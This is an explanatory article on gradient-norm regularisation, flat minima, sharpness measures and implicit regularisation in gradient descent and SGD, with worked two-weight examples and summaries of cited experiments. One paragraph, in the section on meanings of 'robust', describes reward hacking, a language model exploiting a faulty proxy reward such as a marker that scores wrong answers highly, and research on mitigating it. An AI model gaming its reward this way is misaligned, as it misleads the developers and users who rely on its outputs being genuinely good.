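# Gradient-norm regularisation and flat minima: why penalising the squared gradient norm is argued to make neural networks more robust

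## Loss, gradient, curvature and the meanings of "flat" and "robust"

Ordinary training reduces the training loss, which measures how badly a neural network does on its training examples. Gradient-norm regularisation adds a penalty, the squared length of the loss gradient, and reduces the sum of the two. Its proponents argue that the penalty steers training towards "flat" regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and that networks from such regions hold up better when conditions change. Drucker and Le Cun used a related penalty, on gradients with respect to the network's inputs, in 1992. Interest in the version described here, which uses gradients with respect to the weights, grew after *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) showed that ordinary gradient descent behaves roughly as if a weak form of the penalty were already present.

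### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights, and the older VGG16 has about 138 million. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good.

For each training example a loss function ℓ compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns a number, larger for worse outputs. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

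L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(w, xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here w is the vector of all the weights, f(w, xᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th input and tᵢ is the correct answer. The loss L, as a function of w, forms a surface over the space of possible weights, called the loss landscape. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of L's derivatives with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its Euclidean length, the gradient norm ‖∇L‖, is the steepness in that direction.

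Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, again and again:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The step size η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is expensive, so in practice most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Gradient regularisation keeps this procedure and changes the function that it descends, from L to

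L(w) + (γ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope at one point. The Hessian, the square matrix of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of weights, records how the slope changes as the weights move. Take a network with only two weights, a and b, and suppose that its loss is

L = ½(100a² + b²)

The surface is a long, narrow bowl with its lowest point at a = b = 0. The gradient is (100a, b). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, which are its eigenvalues and the curvatures along the two axes of the bowl. Moving 0.1 from the bottom in the a direction raises the loss by 0.5 and the gradient norm to 10, while the same move in the b direction raises the loss by 0.005 and the gradient norm to 0.1.

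The same arithmetic holds close to any minimum. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so a small move of length r from it in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λr². In a real network, the direction for each eigenvalue is a mixture of many weights, but the eigenvalue is still the curvature along that direction.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. In the bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 100η and b by 1 − η. With η = 0.015, a flips sign and halves in size at every step, while b shrinks by only 1.5 per cent. With η above 0.02, each step overshoots the minimum in the a direction by more than the last, and a diverges. Grosse's *Taylor Approximations*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, gives the general rule that a direction converges when the learning rate times its curvature is between 0 and 2.

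The Hessian of a full-size network is too large to write out; for ResNet18 it would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, name the two usual ways around this. Hutchinson's method estimates the sum of the eigenvalues, and the Lanczos method estimates individual eigenvalues. Both need only products of the Hessian with chosen vectors, and the computation for each product grows linearly with the number of weights.

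### Many sets of weights fit the data equally well

Barrett and Dherin use a model with only two weights, which is a better picture of a large network than a bowl with a single lowest point. The model's output is a·b·x, and there is one training example, say x = 1 with correct answer 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits that example exactly, so the minima form a curve. Along the curve, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. The second minimum is therefore about fifty times as sharp as the first, although the two models give the same output for every x. This is a minimal example of the rescaling objection to flatness, which is discussed in "Why flat minima are expected to generalise, and the rescaling objection".

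Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version of the two-weight picture. Suppose a network has n weights and d training examples with one output each, where n is greater than d. If the network is smooth in its weights and can reach zero squared error, then, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the zero-loss weights form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. At every point on this surface, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d that are zero. In the two-weight model, n = 2 and d = 1, so the surface is a curve and the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue. With several outputs per example, d is the number of examples times the number of outputs. A network of 11.7 million weights fitted to 50,000 images with ten outputs each would have a zero-loss surface of about 11.2 million dimensions.

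Fitting the training data exactly is called interpolation. The training loss alone gives no reason to prefer one interpolating network to another, but their performance on new data can differ greatly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, from two starting points. One was the usual random setting of the weights, and the other came from first training the network to fit copies of the images with random labels. Plain SGD on the correct labels reached 100 per cent training accuracy from both, but test accuracy was 84.8 per cent for the first network and 56.0 per cent for the second. The second network's weights also moved much less during training on the correct labels, as though SGD had stopped at the nearest solution.

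When Liu and colleagues added two standard techniques, randomly altered copies of the images and a penalty on the size of the weights, training from the two starting points gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, at about 94 per cent. So it matters which minimum training reaches, and an extra term in the loss can change that. Liu and colleagues describe the difference between the good and bad minima in terms of the complexity of the models, and their experiment does not single out flatness as the property that separates them.

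### Flat minima and the measures of sharpness

The proposal to look for flat minima goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays nearly constant. Many of the weights at a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits than at a sharp one. In the narrow bowl above, being off by 0.01 in a raises the loss by 0.005, as does being off by 0.1 in b, so b needs one decimal place fewer. They reasoned that a network that takes fewer digits to describe is simpler, and that simpler networks overfit less.

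To make the flat region computable, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) put a box around each acceptable set of weights, with its edges parallel to the weight axes, and asked how large the box could be before the network's outputs changed by more than a small tolerance. Their algorithm, flat minimum search, looked for weights with both a low training error and a large box. Later work has mostly measured changes in the loss instead of the outputs, in several ways. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness "is not well defined" and wrote down the definitions then in use. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, also give the average-case definition.

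The table gives the common measures for two bowls. One is the narrow bowl from above, with curvatures 100 and 1, and the other is round, with curvature 60 in every direction.

| Measure | Meaning | Narrow bowl | Round bowl | Flatter bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | curvature in the steepest direction | 100 | 60 | round |
| Hessian trace | sum of all the curvatures | 101 | 120 | narrow |
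| Worst-case rise | largest increase in loss within a set distance (here 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | round |
| Average-case rise | mean increase under random noise in the weights (here standard deviation 0.1) | 0.505 | 0.6 | narrow |
| Low-loss volume | size of the connected region where the loss rises by less than a set amount (here 0.005) | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | narrow |

Two of the five measures rank the round bowl as flatter, and the other three the narrow one. The phrase "flat minimum" doesn't determine which ranking is right. Adaptive versions of the measures scale the change allowed in each weight by that weight's size. This cancels the effect of rescaling in the model a·b·x, so both of the minima compared there have an adaptive largest eigenvalue of 2.

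At a minimum, and for small distances, the worst-case rise depends only on the largest eigenvalue and the average-case rise only on the trace, which is why the rows of the table form pairs. Away from a minimum, the worst-case rise is instead proportional to the length of the (rescaled) gradient, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out for the adaptive form. The same formula therefore measures slope at some points and curvature at others. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the best-known method of training for flatness, is based on the worst-case rise; see "Computing the penalty, and its relation to sharpness-aware minimisation".

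*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the trace and the largest eigenvalue in real networks, both in adaptive form, with versions measured by moving the weights a fixed distance. The versions with larger moves often explained performance on new data much better, while switching from the trace to the largest eigenvalue usually made less difference. On a simple model where they knew which quantity governed performance, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that different definitions of sharpness could show entirely different trends. However, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that the worst-case rise and the Hessian measures agreed closely in small, fully connected networks. They still agreed after switching the training algorithm from SGD to Adam had destroyed their link with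 performance on new data.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Advocates of flat minima call the resulting networks robust, and the word covers at least four properties.

Most commonly, a network is called robust if it does nearly as well on new examples from the same source as on its training examples. The difference in performance is called the generalisation gap. The two ResNet18 networks of Liu and colleagues had gaps of about 15 and 44 percentage points of accuracy. Some researchers also test on data from a different source, such as drawings for a network trained on photographs. A network with a small gap on new data from the same source may still have a large one on data from a different source.

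Weight robustness means that performance changes little when the weights change. It matters in practice when engineers round the weights to save memory, because the network must still perform well afterwards. It is the kind of robustness closest to flatness, since the worst-case and average-case rise both measure how much the training loss increases when the weights change.

Input robustness means that performance changes little when the inputs change, for instance when a photograph is blurred or an attacker alters its pixels. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports errors on corrupted images and resistance to such attacks separately from flatness, which it measures by changing the weights. In *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) warn against confusing their penalty,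 which acts on the weights, with methods that limit a network's sensitivity to its inputs.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample that shows how the step from flatness to robustness can fail. It examines a published formula that uses a measure of flatness in the last layer's weights to calculate a guaranteed safe distance for the inputs. The formula omits the slope of the loss on each example because it assumes the network is at a minimum, but a minimum only makes the average slope zero. In Opazo's dataset of three examples, two pull the weights one way and the third cancels their pull. Moving one input from 1 to 0.99 raised its loss by more than 210 times the amount the formula allowed.

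The last meaning of "robust" comes from training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. Developers can rarely compute the reward they care about, so they use a proxy, such as a second model trained to imitate human preferences or one that marks answers. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model scores well on the proxy by exploiting its errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marker that awards high scores to wrong answers in a particular format. Training is robust in this sense if the true quality of the answers keeps improving even though the proxy is faulty. Because training now maximises reward, the relevant flat places are maxima.

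### The chain of argument

With these terms the case for gradient regularisation becomes a chain in which everything hangs from the first link.

1. Penalising the squared gradient norm leads training to a flat region of the loss. For the reasoning, see "Why a penalty that is zero at every minimum can still favour flat ones"; for the weaker penalty that arises unasked from finite steps, "The same penalty inside ordinary gradient descent"; for the algorithms, "Computing the penalty, and its relation to sharpness-aware minimisation".
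2. A network in a flat region does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. See "Why flat minima are expected to generalise, and the rescaling objection" for the theory and "Tests of the link between flatness and generalisation" for the measurements. "Effect of the penalty on test accuracy" covers experiments that go straight from the penalty to performance on new data.
3. A network in a flat region tolerates changes to its weights. See "Robustness to changes in the weights and in the inputs".
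4. A network in a flat region tolerates changes to its inputs. See the same section.
5. A language model at a flat maximum of a proxy reward is at a place where the proxy is more accurate. See "Robustness to errors in the reward when training language models".

Barrett and Dherin presented the first three links as predictions about ordinary gradient descent, which they expected to produce smaller gradients relative to the loss, flatter minima, higher test accuracy and greater tolerance of changes to the weights. They showed mathematically that gradient descent favours small gradients, but relied on earlier experiments for the step from flatness to test accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also took that step from the literature, citing Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Both papers therefore rely heavily on the second link without establishing it themselves.

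Even if that link fails, the penalty could still be useful. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between whether reducing a quantity during training improves a network and whether that quantity explains which networks do well. Their example is the size of the weights. Penalising it often improves test performance, even though rescaling the weights can change their size greatly without changing the network's outputs. Gradient regularisation could likewise improve test accuracy for reasons that have little to do with flatness.

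The first link also has a problem, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of both bowls, and so the penalty is zero there whatever the curvature.

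## Why a penalty that is zero at every minimum can still favour flat ones

The penalty is zero at the bottom of both bowls, so adding it changes neither the position nor the depth of either minimum. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in trained networks, whose gradient norm is zero once they reach zero training loss. The norm after training therefore can't distinguish networks that will do well on new data from those that won't.

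When the loss is slightly above its minimum, however, the gradient norm differs between sharp and flat directions. In the narrow bowl, a move of 1 along b raises the loss as much as a move of 0.1 along a, but the gradient norm is 1 after the move along b and 10 after the move along a. In general, near a minimum, a displacement along a direction of curvature λ gives ‖∇L‖² = 2λL, so the penalty (γ/2)‖∇L‖² equals γλL. At equal loss, the penalty is therefore proportional to the curvature. It is also proportional to the loss, so any preference for flat minima has to take effect before the loss reaches zero.

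### The Lipschitz argument and its gap

Zhao and colleagues instead justify the penalty using Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some constant K, its values at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between them. If K is small for the loss in a neighbourhood, the loss cannot change much there, which is a reasonable description of a flat region.

To connect K with the gradient norm, they take a minimum w and a nearby setting of the weights w′. By the mean value theorem, some point ζ on the straight line between them satisfies

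L(w′) − L(w) = ∇L(ζ) · (w′ − w)

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|L(w′) − L(w)| ≤ ‖∇L(ζ)‖ ‖w′ − w‖

As w′ approaches w, so does ζ, and the constant in the bound approaches ‖∇L(w)‖. This is the basis for the argument that reducing ‖∇L(w)‖ should lead training to flat minima.

The inequality is correct, but it uses the gradient at ζ, while the penalty uses the gradient at w. In the narrow bowl, suppose w is at the bottom and w′ is 0.1 away in the steep direction. The point ζ is halfway between them, where the gradient norm is 5, and 5 × 0.1 gives the actual rise in loss, 0.5. If w′ is instead 0.1 away in the shallow direction, the gradient norm at ζ is 0.05 and the loss rises by 0.005. The gradient norm at w is zero in both cases, so the hundredfold difference in sharpness appears only in the gradient at ζ, and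 it disappears as w′ approaches w.

Sharp minima also have zero slope, which leaves a similar gap in a remark in Barrett and Dherin's appendix. They reason that because the gradient norm is a slope, an explicit penalty drives a model towards "flat minima (with zero slope)". The Lipschitz argument is still in use. In 2026, Ackermann and colleagues reproduced it to support the first step of their case for gradient regularisation in language models, although they also cited other work for that step.

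One fix is to penalise the largest gradient norm within a set distance of the weights, as *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does. Near a minimum, that quantity is the distance times the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so it measures sharpness. The section "Computing the penalty, and its relation to sharpness-aware minimisation" covers the extra computation this requires.

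### What the penalty does to curvature

The ordinary penalty has a more direct connection with curvature. By the chain rule, the gradient of (γ/2)‖∇L‖² is γH∇L, where H is the Hessian, so gradient descent on the penalised loss follows

∇L + γH∇L

Near a minimum, the gradient of the loss is ∇L = Hd, where H is the Hessian and d is the displacement from the minimum. The gradient of the penalised loss is then (H + γH²)d, so a direction of curvature λ behaves as if its curvature were λ + γλ². With γ = 0.1, a curvature of 1 becomes 1.1, a curvature of 10 becomes 20 and a curvature of 100 becomes 1,100.

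The penalty makes every minimum sharper, and sharp ones disproportionately so. This can favour flat minima because gradient descent settles only where the learning rate times the curvature is below 2. With a learning rate of 0.015 and no penalty, the product is 1.5 for the narrow bowl and 0.9 for the round one, so training can settle in either. With γ = 0.01, the narrow bowl's largest curvature becomes 200 and the product 3, while the round bowl's becomes 96 and the product 1.44. Training can still settle in the round bowl, but in the narrow one each step now overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

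Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM operates far from home*, made this argument for a simplified version of SAM, which computes each update from the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. In a bowl, that version gives exactly the update above, with the size of the uphill move in place of γ. They were interested in training on the whole dataset at once, where the largest curvature tends to rise until the learning rate times the curvature is about 2 and then hover there. Researchers call this state the edge of stability. If the effective curvature is λ + γλ², λ should hover at a lower value.

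They tested this on a fully connected network that sorted images from two classes of CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 0.004, ordinary gradient descent should level off at a curvature of 500. An uphill move of 0.01 lowers the predicted level to about 180. The measured eigenvalues levelled off at the predicted values. These are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the derivatives of the network's outputs, and at zero loss they equal the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian. On a simpler model, quadratic in its weights, SAM strongly suppressed the largest eigenvalues at a learning rate of 0.08. At 0.003 it did not reduce them, and in some runs they ended up larger than without SAM. A stability limit predicts this dependence on the learning rate, because at a small learning rate the limit is far above any curvature reached in training.

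The curvature argument explains why training with large steps cannot stay in a sharp region, but not which minimum training reaches when the steps are small. In linear models, the penalty has no influence on that choice. Karakida and colleagues work out the penalty's gradient for a model with outputs Xθ, where the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, θ holds the weights and the loss is ‖Xθ − y‖²/2. The penalty's gradient is XᵀXXᵀ(Xθ − y), and the loss gradient is Xᵀ(Xθ − y). Both are combinations of the training inputs, so training can only change the weights by adding such combinations. Only one zero-loss solution can be reached this way from a given start, and the penalty changes only how quickly training gets there.

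A linear model has the same Hessian everywhere, so all its minima are equally sharp and the penalty cannot favour one over another. Barrett and Dherin note that their prediction also fails on a Mexican hat surface, where the minima form a circular trough and are all equally flat. The penalty can favour a flat minimum only if the curvature varies along the valley.

### The two-weight model

The smallest model in which it does vary is Barrett and Dherin's two-weight model, f(x) = abx, here with any positive x and y as its one training example. The loss is

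L = (y − abx)²/2

and its minima lie on the curve ab = y/x. Its derivatives are

∂L/∂a = −bx(y − abx)  and  ∂L/∂b = −ax(y − abx)

Squaring and adding them gives ‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)x²(y − abx)², which is 2(a² + b²)x²L. The penalised loss is therefore

L + (γ/2)‖∇L‖² = L(1 + γ(a² + b²)x²)

The factor (a² + b²)x² is the Hessian trace, so this is the same relation as at the start of the section, except that the curvature depends on the weights. Along the curve, the smallest trace is 2xy, at a = b = √(y/x). Every point on the curve computes the same function, so the model can show the penalty selecting flat minima but cannot show any benefit from flatness.

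To see where training ends, let the steps of gradient descent become very small, so that the weights move continuously in the direction of −∇L. This limit is called gradient flow. Multiply ∂L/∂a by a and ∂L/∂b by b, and both products come to −abx(y − abx). Under gradient flow a² changes at the rate −2a·∂L/∂a and b² at the rate −2b·∂L/∂b, so the two rates are equal and

d(a² − b²)/dt = 0

Plain gradient flow therefore keeps a² − b² at its starting value. On the curve of minima, where ab is fixed, this difference determines the trace, because (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b². If the weights start with very different magnitudes, training leads to a sharp minimum, where the training loss has no gradient towards a flatter one.

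With the penalty, a changes at the rate

da/dt = −(1 + γ(a² + b²)x²) ∂L/∂a − 2γx²L·a

and b follows the same equation with a and b exchanged. The first term is the old gradient, sped up by a factor common to both weights, so it still leaves a² − b² alone. The second term pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, like the familiar penalty on the size of the weights, except that its strength is proportional to the loss. Its effect on the difference is

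d(a² − b²)/dt = −4γx²L(a² − b²)

The penalised flow shrinks a² − b² at the rate 4γx²L and approaches a flatter minimum than plain flow would have reached. The shrinking stops when L reaches zero, whether or not a and b have become equal. Over a whole run, the starting value of a² − b² is multiplied by exp(−4γx²∫L dt). The integral is finite because the loss falls quickly near the curve of minima.

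Barrett and Dherin simulated the model with x = 1 and y = 0.6 from two starting points. Solving the flow equations for their starting points and penalty strengths gives these traces at the end of training:

| Starting weights (a, b) | γ | Final trace, plain flow | Final trace, penalised flow | Smallest possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 75, 74.925 | 0.041 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

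The penalty lowers the trace far more from the distant start, even with a smaller γ, because the loss there is very large at first and the penalty acts over a longer path. From the nearer start, even an unlimited γ would lower the trace only to about 2.9. A stronger penalty also makes the loss fall faster, which leaves less time to favour flatter minima, so γ∫L dt approaches a ceiling as γ grows.

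Normalised gradient descent does not stop in this way because dividing the gradient by its length keeps the steps from becoming shorter as the gradient approaches zero. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) gives an example, also with two weights and a curve of minima. A run that began near the minimum (2, 0.71) went on to the flattest one, at (0.79, 1.12), whereas the penalised flow would have stopped almost where it began.

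### Larger models

The conserved difference also appears in models with more than two weights. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (Li, Zhang and He, 2024) studies losses that depend on two groups of weights only through their product, as with the small add-on matrices often used to fine-tune language models. In the limit of small steps, SGD keeps the difference between the squared lengths of the two groups at its starting value, whatever the data. SAM shrinks that difference at a rate set by the gap between the groups' squared gradient norms. In the paper's experiments, the difference shrank faster when the data were noisier. This fits the two-weight model, since noise keeps the gradients large and the selection of flat minima lasts only while they are large.

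Karakida and colleagues obtained a similar result for a diagonal linear network, in which each input has two weights, w₊ and w₋, and an effective coefficient w₊² − w₋². If a = w₊ + w₋ and b = w₊ − w₋, the coefficient is ab and a² − b² = 4w₊w₋, so the network is a set of two-weight models, one per input, that share the training data. Plain gradient flow keeps every product w₊w₋ constant. With the penalty, each product shrinks by an exponential factor, and the main term in the exponent is γ times the integral over training of squared training errors weighted by the inputs.

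This model has more inputs than training examples, and its minima do not all compute the same function, so which one training reaches affects its predictions. Large starting products lead to the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while small ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to rely on few inputs. By shrinking the products, the penalty moves training towards this sparse solution. The proof assumes that training reaches zero loss and that γ is small, and covers only this simple architecture.

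### Local minima, and when the penalty acts

The penalty favours flat minima during the descent, so it works best where flat and sharp minima belong to one connected valley, like the zero-loss surfaces in Cooper's theorem. It will not free training from a separate local minimum. Barrett and Dherin prove that adding the penalty cannot make any neighbouring point lower than a minimum of L, because the penalty is never negative and is zero at the minimum. They warn that with moderate learning rates, at which gradient descent stays close to the penalised flow, training remains trapped in its basin. The instability in the narrow bowl can carry training out of a sharp basin, but only with larger steps.

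The penalty can also turn saddles and maxima of the original loss into local minima. The formula λ + γλ² still holds at these points, where some curvatures are negative, and when γ = 0.1 it turns a curvature of −20 into +20. Any direction with curvature below −1/γ curves upwards in the penalised loss. In the two-weight model with x = 1 and y = 0.6, the point a = b = 0 is a saddle from which plain training escapes easily. Once γ exceeds about 1.7, this point is a local minimum of the penalised loss, and a run that starts close enough to it ends up with an output of zero.

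The integrals over the training path give most weight to the time when the loss is high, usually the beginning. Barrett and Dherin also expect the implicit penalty, which comes from the finite steps of gradient descent, to be most useful at the start of training. They argue that reaching any of the nearby flat minima matters more later.

Experiments on larger networks complicate this. Agarwala and Dauphin trained a wide residual network to classify CIFAR-10 images, using SAM either only for the first 2,500 steps or only after them. The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell soon after they switched SAM on and rose soon after they switched it off. Both schedules gave better test performance than SGD alone, but using SAM late or throughout generally worked better than using it only early. If SAM's only effect were to influence an early choice among minima, using it only late should have helped little.

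The effect could persist in the later phase for two reasons. The stability limit applies whenever the learning rate is large, and the gradient on a small batch can be nonzero even when the average gradient over all the data is small. In the same experiments, the batch gradients under SGD stayed about the same size for the first half of training and then fell by a factor of only about four.

The penalty can do harm at the very start of training. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, trained vision transformers with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate learning rate for each weight from the recent sizes of its gradients. They also used warmup, the common practice of starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually. For the largest of their three models, the penalty raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 10.8 to 12.4 per cent with warmup, but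 lowered it from 18.7 to 16.1 per cent without warmup. They argue that the penalty shrinks gradients that are already falling, which makes Adam's early estimates of gradient size unreliable. The best remedy they tried was to leave the penalty off until warmup had ended.

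## The same penalty inside ordinary gradient descent

Gradient flow in the two-weight model keeps a² − b² constant, but ordinary gradient descent, which moves in finite steps, does not. With x = 1, one step with learning rate η changes a to a + ηb(y − ab) and b to b + ηa(y − ab). Squaring both and subtracting gives a new difference of

(a² − b²)(1 − 2η²L)

so each step shrinks the difference by a fraction 2η²L. The penalised flow shrinks it at the rate 4γL, which over a time η comes to 4γηL. The two are equal when γ = η/2. Finite steps therefore push the weights towards flatter minima about as much as a penalty of strength η/2 would, although nobody has added one.

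Barrett and Dherin call this effect implicit gradient regularisation. It is weak in their simulation of the model, where a learning rate of 0.025 corresponds to γ = 0.0125. Starting from weights (2.8, 3.5), gradient descent ends with a trace of about 4.2, compared with 4.6 for plain flow.

### Backward error analysis

The same calculation works for any smooth loss. Gradient flow follows dw/dt = −∇L, and the gradient changes along the way. Since it changes at the rate −H∇L, the flow after a time η has reached

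w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L

plus terms of order η³. A step of gradient descent uses the starting gradient throughout and lands at w − η∇L, so it leaves the path of the flow by about (η²/2)H∇L.

Numerical analysts usually ask how far such a step strays from the path it was meant to follow. Backward error analysis asks instead which other path the step stays on. Suppose that path obeys dw/dt = −∇L + ηc(w), where c is an unknown correction. After a time η it has reached

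w − η∇L + η²c + (η²/2)H∇L

again up to terms of order η³. This agrees with the gradient descent step if c = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so c is −¼ times the gradient of ‖∇L‖², and the corrected path is gradient flow on

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

This is Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, with γ = η/2 in the form used here. It reduces the error per step from order η² to order η³.

On a quadratic loss, flow on the modified loss follows gradient descent more closely than plain gradient flow does. In a direction where the learning rate times the curvature is 0.5, one step of gradient descent leaves 50 per cent of the distance to the minimum. Over the same time, plain flow leaves 61 per cent and flow on the modified loss leaves 54 per cent.

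### Minibatches

The derivation above covers only full-dataset gradients, but most training uses small batches. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extends it to SGD. Smith and colleagues divide N examples into m = N/B batches of size B and consider one epoch, a pass through the data that uses each batch once. Let L_k be the loss on batch k, and H_k its Hessian.

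Each batch's gradient depends on where the earlier batches have moved the weights. After one epoch, the weights are at

w − mη∇L + η² Σ H_j∇L_k

plus smaller terms, where the sum runs over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j. For every order of the batches there is also the reverse order, in which j comes before k. Averaged over all orders, the sum therefore contains every pair of different batches with weight one half. Gradient flow on L over the same time gives almost the same expression, but its sum also includes the pairs in which j and k are the same batch. The difference is (η²/2) Σ H_k∇L_k, which is what flow on the following modified loss supplies:

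L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ ‖∇L_k(w)‖²

The penalty is now the mean squared norm of the batch gradients. Since the batch gradients average to ∇L, it splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

The full-gradient term is Barrett and Dherin's penalty, which cannot move a global minimum of L because it is zero there. The disagreement term measures how much the batch gradients differ from one another. It can be positive at a minimum of L, where the batch gradients average to zero but need not each be zero, so the modified loss can be lower at a nearby point.

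This happens in a model with one weight and two batches, whose losses are ½(w − 1)² and (3/2)(w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = −0.5, where the batch gradients are −1.5 and +1.5. With η = 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at −0.533. If SGD visits the two batches in random order in each epoch, the average weight at the end of an epoch settles at −0.541. Gradient descent on both batches together settles at −0.5.

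When a network interpolates its training data and each example's loss is at its own minimum, every example's gradient is zero. The disagreement term and the full-gradient term are then both zero, so the minibatch penalty leaves the global minima where they were. Like the full-batch penalty, it can then only influence which global minimum training reaches.

Adding noise to the training labels removes this restriction. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses SGD with label noise, in which each step adds a random error to the correct answers. The gradients then never vanish, and on the surface of minima the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian. The noise makes the weights jitter across the valley, which causes a slow drift along it that lowers the Hessian trace. The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps to cover an appreciable distance,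 and the proof applies in the limit of a vanishing learning rate. In the two-weight model, the drift would carry the weights along the curve to a = b, long after the ordinary penalty had stopped acting.

The disagreement term also explains the rule of thumb that the learning rate should scale with the batch size. Averaged over random batches, the term is close to η/(4B) times the variance of the single-example gradients when B is much smaller than N. If the batches disagree strongly, this term dominates, so the strength of the implicit penalty depends on η/B. Smith and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found similar test accuracy for different batch sizes when η/B was the same and the batches were not too large.

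Another popular theory also centres on η/B, because this ratio sets the amount of random noise in SGD. To separate the theories, Smith and colleagues repeated each small step n times on the same batch before moving to the next. For a given total movement per batch, this leaves the noise theory's prediction unchanged but divides the implicit penalty by n. With the learning rate tuned for each n, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent for ordinary SGD to 88.8 per cent for n = 16, even though the latter run made 16 times as many updates. This counts against the noise theory but doesn't single out the gradient penalty, because repeating steps also forces training to use smaller ones, which are stable in sharper regions.

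The modified loss of Smith and colleagues describes the average over all batch orders, whereas a real run uses one order. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derived a modified loss for a few steps with the actual batches in their actual order. For two steps, it contains a term that is lower when the gradient on the second batch points the same way as the gradient on the first. They also observed that the modified loss is not unique. Matching a discrete step fixes the correction only at the point where the step begins, so several flows fit the step equally well. The gradient penalty comes from choosing one of these flows, which has the advantage that the same loss applies at every step.

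### The MNIST learning-rate sweeps

Because the implicit penalty is proportional to the learning rate, Barrett and Dherin tested its predicted effects by varying the learning rate. They trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten MNIST digits, using 50 to 1,600 units per layer, seven learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5 and a batch size of 32. They excluded networks that never reached 100 per cent training accuracy, either because training diverged or because the learning rate was too small for it to finish. They compared the rest at the point where each had its highest test accuracy.

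The squared derivative of the loss, averaged over the weights, was smaller in networks trained with larger learning rates and in larger networks. Test accuracy rose with both learning rate and network size. In networks with 400 units per layer, larger learning rates made the slope of the loss smaller, and it stayed smaller after random changes to the weights. ResNet18 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 512 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2.

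The result for network size is less informative about the penalty than the result for learning rate. Barrett and Dherin write the penalty as ηn/4 times the mean squared derivative, where n is the number of weights, and conclude that larger networks are more strongly regularised. But the mean includes division by n, which cancels the n in front, so the modified loss is L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size. A larger network could therefore have a smaller mean squared derivative just because the same gradient norm is spread over more weights.

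Changing the learning rate has its own problem, because it also changes several other things. With a larger learning rate, training moves further in the same number of steps and reaches a lower loss, where gradients are smaller anyway. Barrett and Dherin tried to control for this by dividing the squared gradient by the loss. They also compared networks after the same number of steps, and after the same product of steps and learning rate. In both comparisons, the ratio was smaller for larger learning rates.

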